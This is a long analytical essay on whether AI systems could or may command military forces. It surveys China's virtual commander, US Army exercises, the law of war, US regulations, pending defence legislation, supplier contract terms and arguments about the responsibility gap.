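An AI has held authority over whole forces, but only in war games. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Chen, 2024) reported that researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, in Shijiazhuang, had built a "virtual commander". They gave it supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA.

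The PLA uses simulations to test its plans for conflicts such as one over Taiwan, and somebody has to decide what to do when events depart from the plan. Chinese researchers built a virtual commander because, according to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*, there weren't enough senior commanders to take part. Repeating the simulations makes the shortage worse, since a general who spent half a day on each of 500 runs of a plan would need 250 days. Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), in *Virtual commander’s operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, say that existing simulations were hard to run without people because they had no command element able to make intelligent decisions.

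Jia and colleagues modelled how a commander thinks and behaves, and based the design on naturalistic decision theory, a body of research on how experienced people decide under pressure. A fire chief or a colonel often recognises a situation as similar to an earlier one and adopts the first plan that seems likely to work, without comparing every option. Casawi's *WORLD’S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, a reworded version of the newspaper story, describes the program doing much the same, searching its memory for similar cases and settling for a satisfactory plan.

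The researchers gave it the calm, unimpulsive temperament of a seasoned strategist, and they could adjust that temperament. EurAsian Times says it has versions that mimic particular generals, such as Peng Dehuai, who took risks against American forces in Korea, and the cautious Lin Biao. Casawi mentions the two men only to show how much commanders differ, so the claim that some versions mimic them may be a misreading. Either way, a program with an adjustable tolerance for risk is far from a model of one person's mind.

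The designers also limited the program's memory. When its store of knowledge is full, it discards some, in imitation of human forgetting. This makes it more useful for testing plans, because the PLA's human commanders forget things too, and a plan that works under a commander with perfect memory might not work under them.

This program meets the definition within the game. It gave orders to the simulated forces, no human adopted them one by one, and it could make a new plan when the old one failed. But none of its subordinates could refuse an order or die from one, and nobody had to answer to a family or a court. The college confined the program to the laboratory, and Chen reports that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The press accounts give no scores against human generals, so they don't show how well it commanded.

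The Chinese program was not clearly the first of its kind. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes a model being added to an American simulation, the Joint Warfare System, to assess the situation and choose a course of action. A second model biased those choices to reflect a commander's leadership style. The Chinese program may have had wider authority and more ability to learn, but simulated commanders with adjustable personalities were already more than twenty years old.

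### What followed in China

Later Chinese work has mostly put AI beside a human commander, as with the battalion agent that Chinese researchers presented in 2026. The agent identifies the missing facts on which a mission depends and recommends how to get them. Unlike the virtual commander, it needs a human commander whom it can advise. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian account of the Hong Kong report, calls it a "digital chief of staff" and says the researchers tested it against five officers with an average of 12 years' service. According to DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, a Turkish report, the agent has no reference point when the commander is new or has no recorded decisions, and its training covered only beach landings.

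AI also plays the enemy in training, where it can outwit people without giving any of them orders. In *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, an article in the PLA's official newspaper, 张, 李 and 毛 (2026) describe a Rocket Force brigade training against an "intelligent" opposing force that can fire digital munitions. In the session they watched, a human commander ordered his troops to full readiness as an unidentified aircraft approached, then had to cope when jamming failed to stop it.

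Some Chinese officers want to go further. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called for algorithms to produce the best plans and for AI to automate decisions in real time. Depending on which decisions he means, his proposal could cover anything from an air defence gun to an AI commander.

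China's shortage of experienced commanders has become a political matter. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, writes that five of the six officers Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone, most recently in a purge in January 2026. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the PLA's key posts have permanent holders. Lim thinks Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he has removed or doesn't trust. Lim infers this motive mainly from purchases of decision aids, and buying decision aids doesn't give a machine authority over a unit.

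Lim's warning about data is more solid. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and China's military regulations now condemn fabricated training results. A virtual commander that learned from such records might rely on a division that could barely deploy. Systems that work mainly from sensor data are much less exposed to this problem.

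### Whether an AI could learn to command

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen argue that neither more or better data nor more computing power would make AI much use in command, whether in a battle or in the strategy of a war. They say machine learning relies on induction, which draws general patterns from many examples, while war demands abduction, which looks for the explanation that would make sense of a puzzling fact. An image model that has seen ten thousand guns can recognise another, but a sergeant who suspects that guns are decoys because they have left no tracks is reasoning abductively. Hunter and Bowen hold that one form of logic can't replace the other, and Wilcox and Metcalf also think language models lack abduction.

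The strongest reply is that the way a system learns doesn't determine how it can reason afterwards. People also learn from examples. A language model trains by predicting text, but the text includes medical diagnoses, accident investigations and detective stories, which it predicts better if it can work out explanations. Whether it has acquired that ability has to be tested. Digi24 reports that in one simulated landing the Chinese battalion agent detected that the enemy's reserves were missing, flagged this as a danger, and recommended sending scouts to look for an ambush. This looks like abduction, but it could also be a habit learned from many simulated landings, and a press account of a single incident can't show which it was.

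Human command may also involve more induction than Hunter and Bowen's argument suggests. If the theory behind the virtual commander is right, experienced officers often act by matching the present to remembered cases. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, treats the study of enemy doctrine as deduction and the analysis of the enemy's recent operations as induction, and calls both foundations of military intelligence. Hunter and Bowen don't deny that commanders use several kinds of inference, but in a passage that the Modern War Institute quotes, they say command also takes the judgement to know when to use each. This standard is harder for a machine to meet, but a test could measure it too.

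The practical difficulty of training an AI to command gives their conclusion better support. Wars are few, and nobody learns how one would have gone under a different plan. The enemy also changes his methods after seeing yours. A simulation can supply a million battles, but if it lets tanks cross soft ground where real tanks would sink, an AI that trains in it will learn to send tanks that way and will keep winning in the simulation. Human generals have fought few wars too, but they have a lifetime of experience with things such as mud, tired people and late trains, and a language model has at least read about those.

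The evidence doesn't show that an AI has learned to command, or that one never could. A useful trial would give human generals and an AI the same simulated campaign to command and change one of its rules halfway through without telling them. For example, tanks might start to sink in soft ground. The trial would compare how quickly the generals and the AI worked out why they had lost contact with the tanks.

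### A corps headquarters played by AI

The exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College is a good test of the definition, because 61 students played a division's staff and an AI system played the corps above them. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) explains that the faculty had only one officer to play the whole corps headquarters, a member of the Army's medical service with little experience of targeting. The AI system, which had access to doctrine, the corps order and the students' slides, made up for the missing staff and experience.

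The system produced daily updates on three divisions and estimates of the damage their attacks had done. When the faculty made a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the system generated two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the units. Its summaries averaged 20 pages, while those from earlier years had rarely exceeded three. They included an updated commander's intent and guidance on reallocating air support.

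Writing the intent is a commander's job, but the article credits the medical officer with producing the guidance, with the AI's help, and the faculty controlled the pace and chose many of the events. The same software could have been either staff or commander, depending on how its output reached the students. If the medical officer adopted the output first, the AI was the corps staff and the officer was the corps commander, though quite possibly a nominal one, for lack of the competence to find faults in a targeting plan. If the output went straight to the students and they had to follow it, the AI was the commander within the exercise.

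The AI was also acting as umpire, deciding how many enemy guns the artillery had destroyed, which a real corps commander doesn't get to do. By the third day the staff had fed the system's summaries back into it, and it was forecasting enemy movements five days ahead. The article presents this as a success. It may have been one for training, but by then the system could have been treating a rocket battery it had invented on the first day as an established part of the enemy's army.

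### The colonel is dead

Suppose a shell kills the brigade's colonel at five in the morning, while one battalion is on the road to the bridge and another is still in the woods. The AI staff officer has the colonel's intent, the plan, every running estimate and a working link to both battalions. The executive officer is next in line to command, but nobody can reach him for twenty minutes.

The AI can do a great deal in that time without commanding anyone. It can tell the battalions who the new commander is and keep the supply convoys moving on the roads the colonel chose. If the bridge falls at ten past five, and the colonel had ordered everyone to head for the ford in that case, the AI can pass on the order. The colonel made that decision while alive, and it stands until someone with authority changes it.

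Then refugees fill the road to the ford. The colonel's intent was to get the division across before the enemy's reserve arrived, and it didn't mention refugees. Pushing through the crowd would serve that intent, but waiting or crossing further north without the engineers might too. If the AI picks one and the battalions have to obey, it is commanding the brigade. This is true even if it acts on the colonel's recorded intent, because an intent leaves the choice of means to whoever acts on it, and here that choice includes how many civilians to endanger.

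The battalion commanders also know the commander's intent, and under mission command they are expected to act on it. But they still need to coordinate matters such as who crosses the river first and who gets the artillery. The AI can propose an answer, and the senior of the two can adopt it over the radio in less than a minute, but the two may disagree. If the brigade's standing orders give the senior officer the last word, a human commands until the executive officer arrives. If the orders give priority to the AI's sequence, the AI commands the brigade for the rest of those twenty minutes, even if whoever wrote the orders only meant to prevent congestion at the river.

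## Where the rule against AI commanding troops is written

No treaty on AI command exists, and the rule that a human commands has no single source. The law of war assumes a human commander. US law and Army regulations reserve command for people with military rank, so a standing order that gave an AI the final decision on which troops cross a river first would break them. The evidence for a Chinese ban is a newspaper report and a party slogan. Most of the texts that mention AI deal with the use of force or the launch of nuclear weapons, and have little to do with giving orders to soldiers.

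### The law of war

Article 1 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 sets four conditions that a militia or volunteer corps must meet to have the rights of an army. Its members must carry arms openly, wear an emblem recognisable at a distance and follow the laws of war, and their commander must be "a person responsible for his subordinates". Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which binds every state, repeats the phrase in its rules on prisoners of war. If a resistance group meets the conditions, an enemy who captures one of its fighters must treat him as a prisoner of war and can't try him merely for having fought.

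Nobody in 1907 or 1949 could have meant a computer program by "a person", although a commander who existed as a brain emulation would raise a harder question. But both articles attach the condition to militias. The Geneva article covers a state's regular armed forces in a separate paragraph that sets no conditions. Some lawyers think the drafters assumed that a regular army has responsible commanders, so the conditions apply to it as well. The US government took a similar view in 2002, when it held the Taliban to all four conditions and denied them prisoner-of-war status. On that reading, captured soldiers from a regular brigade under an AI commander might lose prisoner-of-war protection, whereas their status wouldn't change if the conditions apply only to militias.

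Even for a militia, the phrase only sets a condition. A resistance group that let an AI give its orders would commit no crime by doing so. But its captured fighters could face trial for fighting as a result, while whoever installed the software might be safe in another country.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, covers both regular and irregular forces, but its Article 43 drops the word "person". It requires armed forces to be "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates" and to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. A state that put an AI in charge of one brigade could argue that the brigade was still under a responsible command because a human general commanded the division above it. The argument would fail if AI systems held every command post up to the top. Article 43 therefore seems to require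 a human somewhere in the chain of command, but not at any particular level.

Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol are harder to reconcile with an AI commander. Article 87 obliges states to require their commanders to prevent breaches of the law by the people under them, to report breaches, and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under Article 86, superiors face punishment if they had information that should have warned them of a subordinate's breach and did not do what they could to prevent it. A program could carry out some of these duties, perhaps better than a tired human commander, for example by checking every planned strike against a list of hospitals. But Article 86 relies on punishing commanders who neglect their duties, which nobody can do to a program.

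Both articles concern human subordinates, and a drone is neither a member of the armed forces nor a "person" under a colonel's control. A colonel who sends a drone that hits the wrong lorry is responsible mainly under a different part of the protocol, which sets out the precautions that people who plan or decide on an attack must take.

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, contains the clearest rule on punishing commanders. Article 28 applies to a military commander or a "person effectively acting as a military commander", and another article limits the court to natural persons (human beings). Suppose an AI in command of the brigade orders a battalion to fire on the refugees on the road to the ford, and the soldiers obey. The court could try the soldiers but not the AI. It could also try the human general above the AI if he had effective control of the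 brigade, knew or should have known what was about to happen, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Article 28 gives a general a strong reason not to put an AI in command, but it doesn't forbid it.

These treaties also bind different states. China and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I, while the United States signed but never ratified it. None of the three belongs to the International Criminal Court. American law has its own version of command responsibility, dating from 1946, when the Supreme Court let stand the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to restrain his troops.

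### China's unwritten ban

The claim that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces comes from Chen's newspaper report on the virtual commander that a Chinese college confined to its laboratory. Chen supports it with the principle "The Party commands the gun" and adds that only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body in charge of the armed forces, may mobilise the PLA. Neither is about AI as such. Mao Zedong stated the principle in 1938 and added that the gun must never command the Party. A human general who ignored the commission's orders would violate the principle, but a program that carried them out faithfully would not, at least on a literal reading.

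Chen names no regulation that contains the ban, and no published Chinese regulation appears to state it. The PLA keeps much of its doctrine secret, so an unpublished order may exist.

Other Chinese military writing doesn't settle the matter. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) wrote in the PLA Navy's newspaper that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, and that officers, soldiers and ordinary people still determine how a war ends. This view of the nature of war is compatible with an AI commander. Zhang also predicted that new networks of weapons would "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". It would be odd for a military newspaper to print that prediction if a well-known regulation forbade such a change.

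Fear of losing control over AI doesn't seem to be behind the ban either. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA links for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. They found little discussion of AI acting outside human control or of the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, both common subjects in Western writing. They warn that journals may be a poor guide to what the PLA does in practice.

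The PLA states many times a year in its own newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, that human commanders make the final decision. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026, and used keywords for AI, command and party control to narrow them to about 57,000. Of these, 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025 explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

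Most of this increase reflects the newspaper's growing interest in AI. Articles that mention AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share that asserted the commander's authority rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled, and they were only slightly more likely to include that assertion in 2025 than in 2018. The newspaper has kept making the point as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

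Lim presents the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper uses certain phrases, since the method was keyword matching, not a close reading of each article. One of the phrases, "human-in-the-loop", could also describe a lieutenant confirming artillery strikes for an AI that commands the brigade. Nothing appears in the newspaper without official permission, so the count shows what the PLA is willing to commit itself to in public, but it can't show what officers believe. A newspaper article also doesn't have the force of an order.

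The newspaper's reason for keeping humans in command differs from Chen's. One 2025 article argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. In Lim's collection, arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumber arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against overinterpreting this ratio, because defending the commander's role also protects the officer corps from political interference.

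Meanwhile, Xi Jinping has removed many of the commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. The purge of January 2026 left the Central Military Commission with two members, Xi himself and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. It also left the Joint Staff Department, which plans the PLA's operations, without a chief for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim sees a contradiction between the newspaper's promise and Xi's apparent bet on AI. But the two are formally compatible, because the newspaper's rule requires a human commander to make the final decision, and an inexperienced officer in an acting post would satisfy it by signing whatever a decision aid proposed.

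### Who may command in the United States

American law has rules on who may command, although nobody wrote them with AI in mind. Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, sets the chain of command from the president through the secretary of defence to the combatant commanders. The president can assign only officers to lead the combatant commands. When units of different services serve together, the highest-ranking eligible officer commands them unless the president directs otherwise. A regular officer's commission can go only to a person who is a US citizen, of good moral character and physically fit for service.

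Army Regulation 600-20, *Army Command Policy*, applies the same idea to units such as the brigade. It defines a commander as a commissioned or warrant officer who exercises primary command authority over an organisation by virtue of grade and assignment. Civilians other than the president may not exercise command, though the Army can put a civilian in general supervision of an installation, such as a test range. The regulation doesn't mention computers, but it excludes an AI because an AI also has no military grade.

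If the colonel dies, the regulation gives command to the senior soldier regularly assigned to the unit. Nothing in it allows a program to hold the post until someone arrives, even for twenty minutes. The Army could amend the regulation itself, but only Congress could change the statutes. Many of Title 10's provisions on command concern senior posts and mixed forces, so the bar on an AI company commander probably comes mainly from the regulation.

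Military law on disobedience supports the same conclusion. The Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes soldiers who disobey a superior commissioned officer, a warrant officer or a noncommissioned officer. It also punishes those who fail to obey a general order or any other lawful order "issued by a member of the armed forces". An AI is not an officer or any other member of the armed forces, so a battalion that ignored an AI's instruction to go to the ford would not have disobeyed an order in the legal sense.

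A general could try to get around this by ordering soldiers to obey the system's directions as if they were the general's own. A soldier who ignored the system would then be disobeying the general. The system would only be a controller if the general had also set its purpose and limits. If the general had set neither, the order would give command to a system that the regulation bars from holding it. A military court might well find such an order unlawful, but no court seems to have faced the question.

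These rules contain the clearest written bar to an AI commander, and they exclude AI only because it isn't an officer. They don't limit how much staff work an AI may do, and they don't require a colonel to read a plan before signing it.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Public debate usually focuses on a different text, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators using autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

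The directive doesn't require a human to approve each shot. An officer who chooses the area and time and switches on a weapon that picks its own targets may have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive also covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to an AI that orders four thousand soldiers to the ford, even if hundreds of them die there.

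The Pentagon wants to change the directive. The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, reports on a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2026. The chairman, Joni Ernst, noted that the budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones and other uncrewed systems, had risen from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. She said the directive was not designed for that pace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, answered that it "absolutely needs updating". He mentioned machines that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and an interceptor in space that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within about 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released its decoys.

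Both examples concern weapons or machines that act faster or closer to danger than people can. Neither requires an AI that gives orders to soldiers, so a revision could loosen the limits on autonomous weapons without changing the rules on command. Michael also expects the policy to change more often than before. The Pentagon can rewrite an internal directive without a vote in Congress, which is one reason several members of Congress want a statute.

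### The 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes this as the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI. The draft would write the directive's phrase about human judgment into law. It would also require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

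That second phrase comes from a bill by Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) links it to the rapid spread of AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine. *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from the senator's office, says the aim is to "keep humans in command" of decisions on the use of force. An AI that chose a brigade's objective but left each strike to a human would therefore not clearly violate it.

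Responsibility is also a weaker requirement than judgement, because a general can be responsible for a strike he never considered. Some of the draft's practical requirements would do more to prevent humans from commanding in name only. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators receive enough data to monitor a system and be able to stop it or take manual control, and that systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators could use these records to see whether the human who approved a strike had any basis for judging it. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses. It would have the Pentagon's testing office check the systems, though the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

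The draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), shows how hard it is to turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" into a rule. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails to work as designed, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. These levels grade the weapon's danger but don't specify what a human must know or decide before using it.

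The design rules in the Coons-Reed bill come closer to addressing command. Before development, officials would have to verify that a system will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or stop and ask an operator. These limits are close to those the colonel set for the twenty drones. But the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to describe an AI that only gives orders to people. A lawyer could argue that such an AI is an "artificial intelligence capability", a separate category that the bill also subjects to review. The bill treats a capability as Level 2 if its failure would severely affect the mission, and an AI in charge of a brigade would surely qualify.

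Another exemption would let the Pentagon use a weapon that no human continuously monitors if the secretary had found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), human oversight and a manual override would stay in place "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The sponsors treat continuous supervision of weapons as a safety measure that reliable enough machines could make unnecessary. The Army's rules on command contain no such threshold, and an AI would lack a commission however reliable it became.

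The House version of the defence bill would order the Pentagon to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. In July two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the act would forbid intentionally lethal strikes without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, says in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) that no machine should have the power to decide on its own to kill a human being. An AI commander could stay outside the bill's wording by ordering soldiers to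 do the killing.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the defence bill's history. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A week earlier, the Senate had tried to start debate on its own version, but the vote of 50 to 46 fell short of the 60 votes needed, and the Senate did not return to it. Staff of the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise.

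The compromise was nearly ready in early December. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reports that lawmakers expected to attach it to a bill that would keep the government open after 11 December. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took the first step on 3 December by starting the process for a vote on an empty bill to be filled in later (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, 2026). Thune said the text might appear that weekend. The main dispute was over money for the war with Iran, and it remained unclear which AI provisions had survived the negotiations.

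If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the committees have to start again. The AI rules might then return in much the same form, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed, a sponsor of the original bill, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Limits in suppliers' contracts

For a time, the strictest limits on American military AI came from a supplier, Anthropic, which refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk because of this refusal. The Cipher Brief reports that Michael made a wider complaint, telling senators that Anthropic's terms of service prevented "battlefield management, directing interceptions, developing weapons systems". If he described them correctly, the terms came closer than any weapons statute to keeping an AI from running a battle. But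 Michael was one party to the dispute, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not by itself stop an AI from giving orders to soldiers.

Michael also objected that Anthropic had questioned the use of its software in the early 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and he concluded that the company was not a reliable partner. He said Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which allow all lawful uses. Under such a contract, only statutes, regulations and treaties limit what the buyer may do.

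The government did not hold to one position. According to The Cipher Brief, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles overruled the Pentagon's designation for Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence. The revised contract leaves out the "any lawful use" clause and restricts the processing of data on American citizens, which is a limit on surveillance rather than on command.

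A supplier's terms bind only its own customers, and a customer who dislikes them can look for another model. The terms' greater effect may have been on Congress. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) presents the Coons-Reed bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insist on safeguards. A statute would apply to every supplier and remain in force when contracts change.

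### International texts on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has the most direct wording on command of any international text. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It calls for AI to be used in military operations within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Putting an AI in command of a brigade would be hard to reconcile with that wording, unless "human chain" only means that the AI has humans above it. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no penalty for states that ignore it.

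Formal negotiations have focused on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, a group of government experts agreed in September 2026 on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it should be legally binding. The group deals with what happens after someone activates a weapon, so its work does not cover a machine that gives orders to infantry.

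The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with this text. It gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop the instrument further and then recommend its legal form. UN secretary-general António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible.

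The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result, Anews reports. The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the weapons convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners have suggested the General Assembly as another place to negotiate. A treaty negotiated there would not need every state's consent, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join it.

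### Nuclear commitments

Governments have insisted on human control most readily for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then. Both statements are political, so a later government can abandon them without breaking a treaty.

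The Senate committee's text would go further for the United States by banning the use of AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the text omits Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. An AI could therefore choose the targets, draft the plan and recommend a launch, as long as a human made the final decision. The three allies' 2022 declaration is broader on this point because it also covers actions that inform the decision.

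A president could still be nominally in command with only a few minutes to respond to a warning and no information except what an AI had selected. A ban on AI launch decisions also doesn't cover an AI that commands a tank brigade, so these commitments aren't evidence of a general rule against AI commanders.

The table compares the texts by what they would mean for an army that wanted to put an AI in command of a brigade.

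| Text | Whom it covers | What it requires | Force | Would it bar an AI from commanding a brigade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Regulations, art. 1; Third Geneva Convention, art. 4 | Militias and resistance groups; on some readings, regular forces too | A commander who is "a person responsible for his subordinates" | Binding, as a condition of legal protection | No, but captured soldiers might lose prisoner-of-war status |
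| Additional Protocol I, arts. 43, 86 and 87 | Forces of states that have joined, including China and Russia but not the United States | A responsible command, and commanders who prevent and punish breaches | Binding treaty | Probably, if no human stood above the AI; otherwise open to argument |
| Rome Statute, art. 28 | Human commanders within the court's jurisdiction | Proper control over the forces under them | Criminal liability after a crime | No, but human superiors could face trial |
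| "The Party commands the gun" and the PLA's newspaper | The PLA | Party control of the army, and a human commander's final decision | Political principle and official line | Contrary to the official line, but no published regulation appears to forbid it |
| Title 10 and Army Regulation 600-20 | US forces; the regulation covers the Army | Command by eligible people with military rank | Statute and regulation | Yes, unless the Army or Congress changes the rules |
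| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Internal policy that the Pentagon wants to revise | No, it covers weapons |
| Senate committee's text for the 2027 defence bill | The Pentagon | Human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" over force; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Not law in early December 2026 | Not expressly |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Its customers | No fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance; by the Pentagon's account, no battlefield management | Contract | Possibly, but only with Anthropic's models |
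| Political Declaration on military AI | More than fifty states, without China or Russia | A responsible human chain of command | Not binding | Contrary to its wording, but without any penalty |
| Geneva text on autonomous weapons | No state yet | Rules for weapons that select and attack targets | Unfinished; experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028 | No, it covers weapons |
| Nuclear commitments of 2022 and 2024 | The United States, Britain, France and China | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Political statements | No |

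## The arguments for and against the rule

The US Army could probably let an AI command a company by rewriting its own regulation, so the strength of the present rule depends on the reasons for keeping it. Its defenders argue that an AI can't be held accountable for the orders it gives, might obey unlawful orders from above, is too unreliable, and would make it easier for a few people to seize control of an army. Opponents argue that AI command could save lives, and that an army without it will lose to one that has it. Better technology would defeat only some of these arguments.

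### Responsibility

1. Someone must be able to answer for the deaths an army causes.
2. An AI can't answer for them.
3. If an AI commands, no human can fairly answer for them either.
4. So an AI may not command.

The idea that a machine could leave nobody to blame goes back at least to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they can control. We blame a candle's owner if it burns the house down, because the owner knew the risk, but we blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, there may be nobody with enough control over its actions to be responsible for them, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap. He imagines a Mars rover that remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross, relies on that experience and drives into a hole. The operator didn't command this, and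 the programmer couldn't have known what the rover would learn. Many of today's language models stop learning once the developer releases them, but their behaviour in a new situation is still not easy to predict.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. Sparrow, who later co-wrote the paper on minotaurs, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers built it to make its own choices and may have warned the buyer that it could choose badly. The officer who launched it didn't pick the target. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but don't understand enough to deserve punishment.

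One objection is that some deaths in war are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to reach it. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. A state could treat deaths under an AI commander the same way and compensate the families. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to any method of war that normally leaves nobody to blame. He thinks an army owes the families of the enemy dead an account of who decided to kill them and why, and that an army that can't give one treats its enemies like vermin. State compensation would also deter future crimes much less than prison does.

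Sparrow considers whether the AI itself could be held responsible. He discusses docking its wages, restricting its freedom and destroying it, but argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to pity. If it did, it would be a moral person, and its army would have to mourn it like any other soldier. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard, though he doesn't claim to have proved that they can't. An army can retrain or delete a faulty AI, but that fixes the fault without punishing the AI. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this difficulty with punishing machines the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

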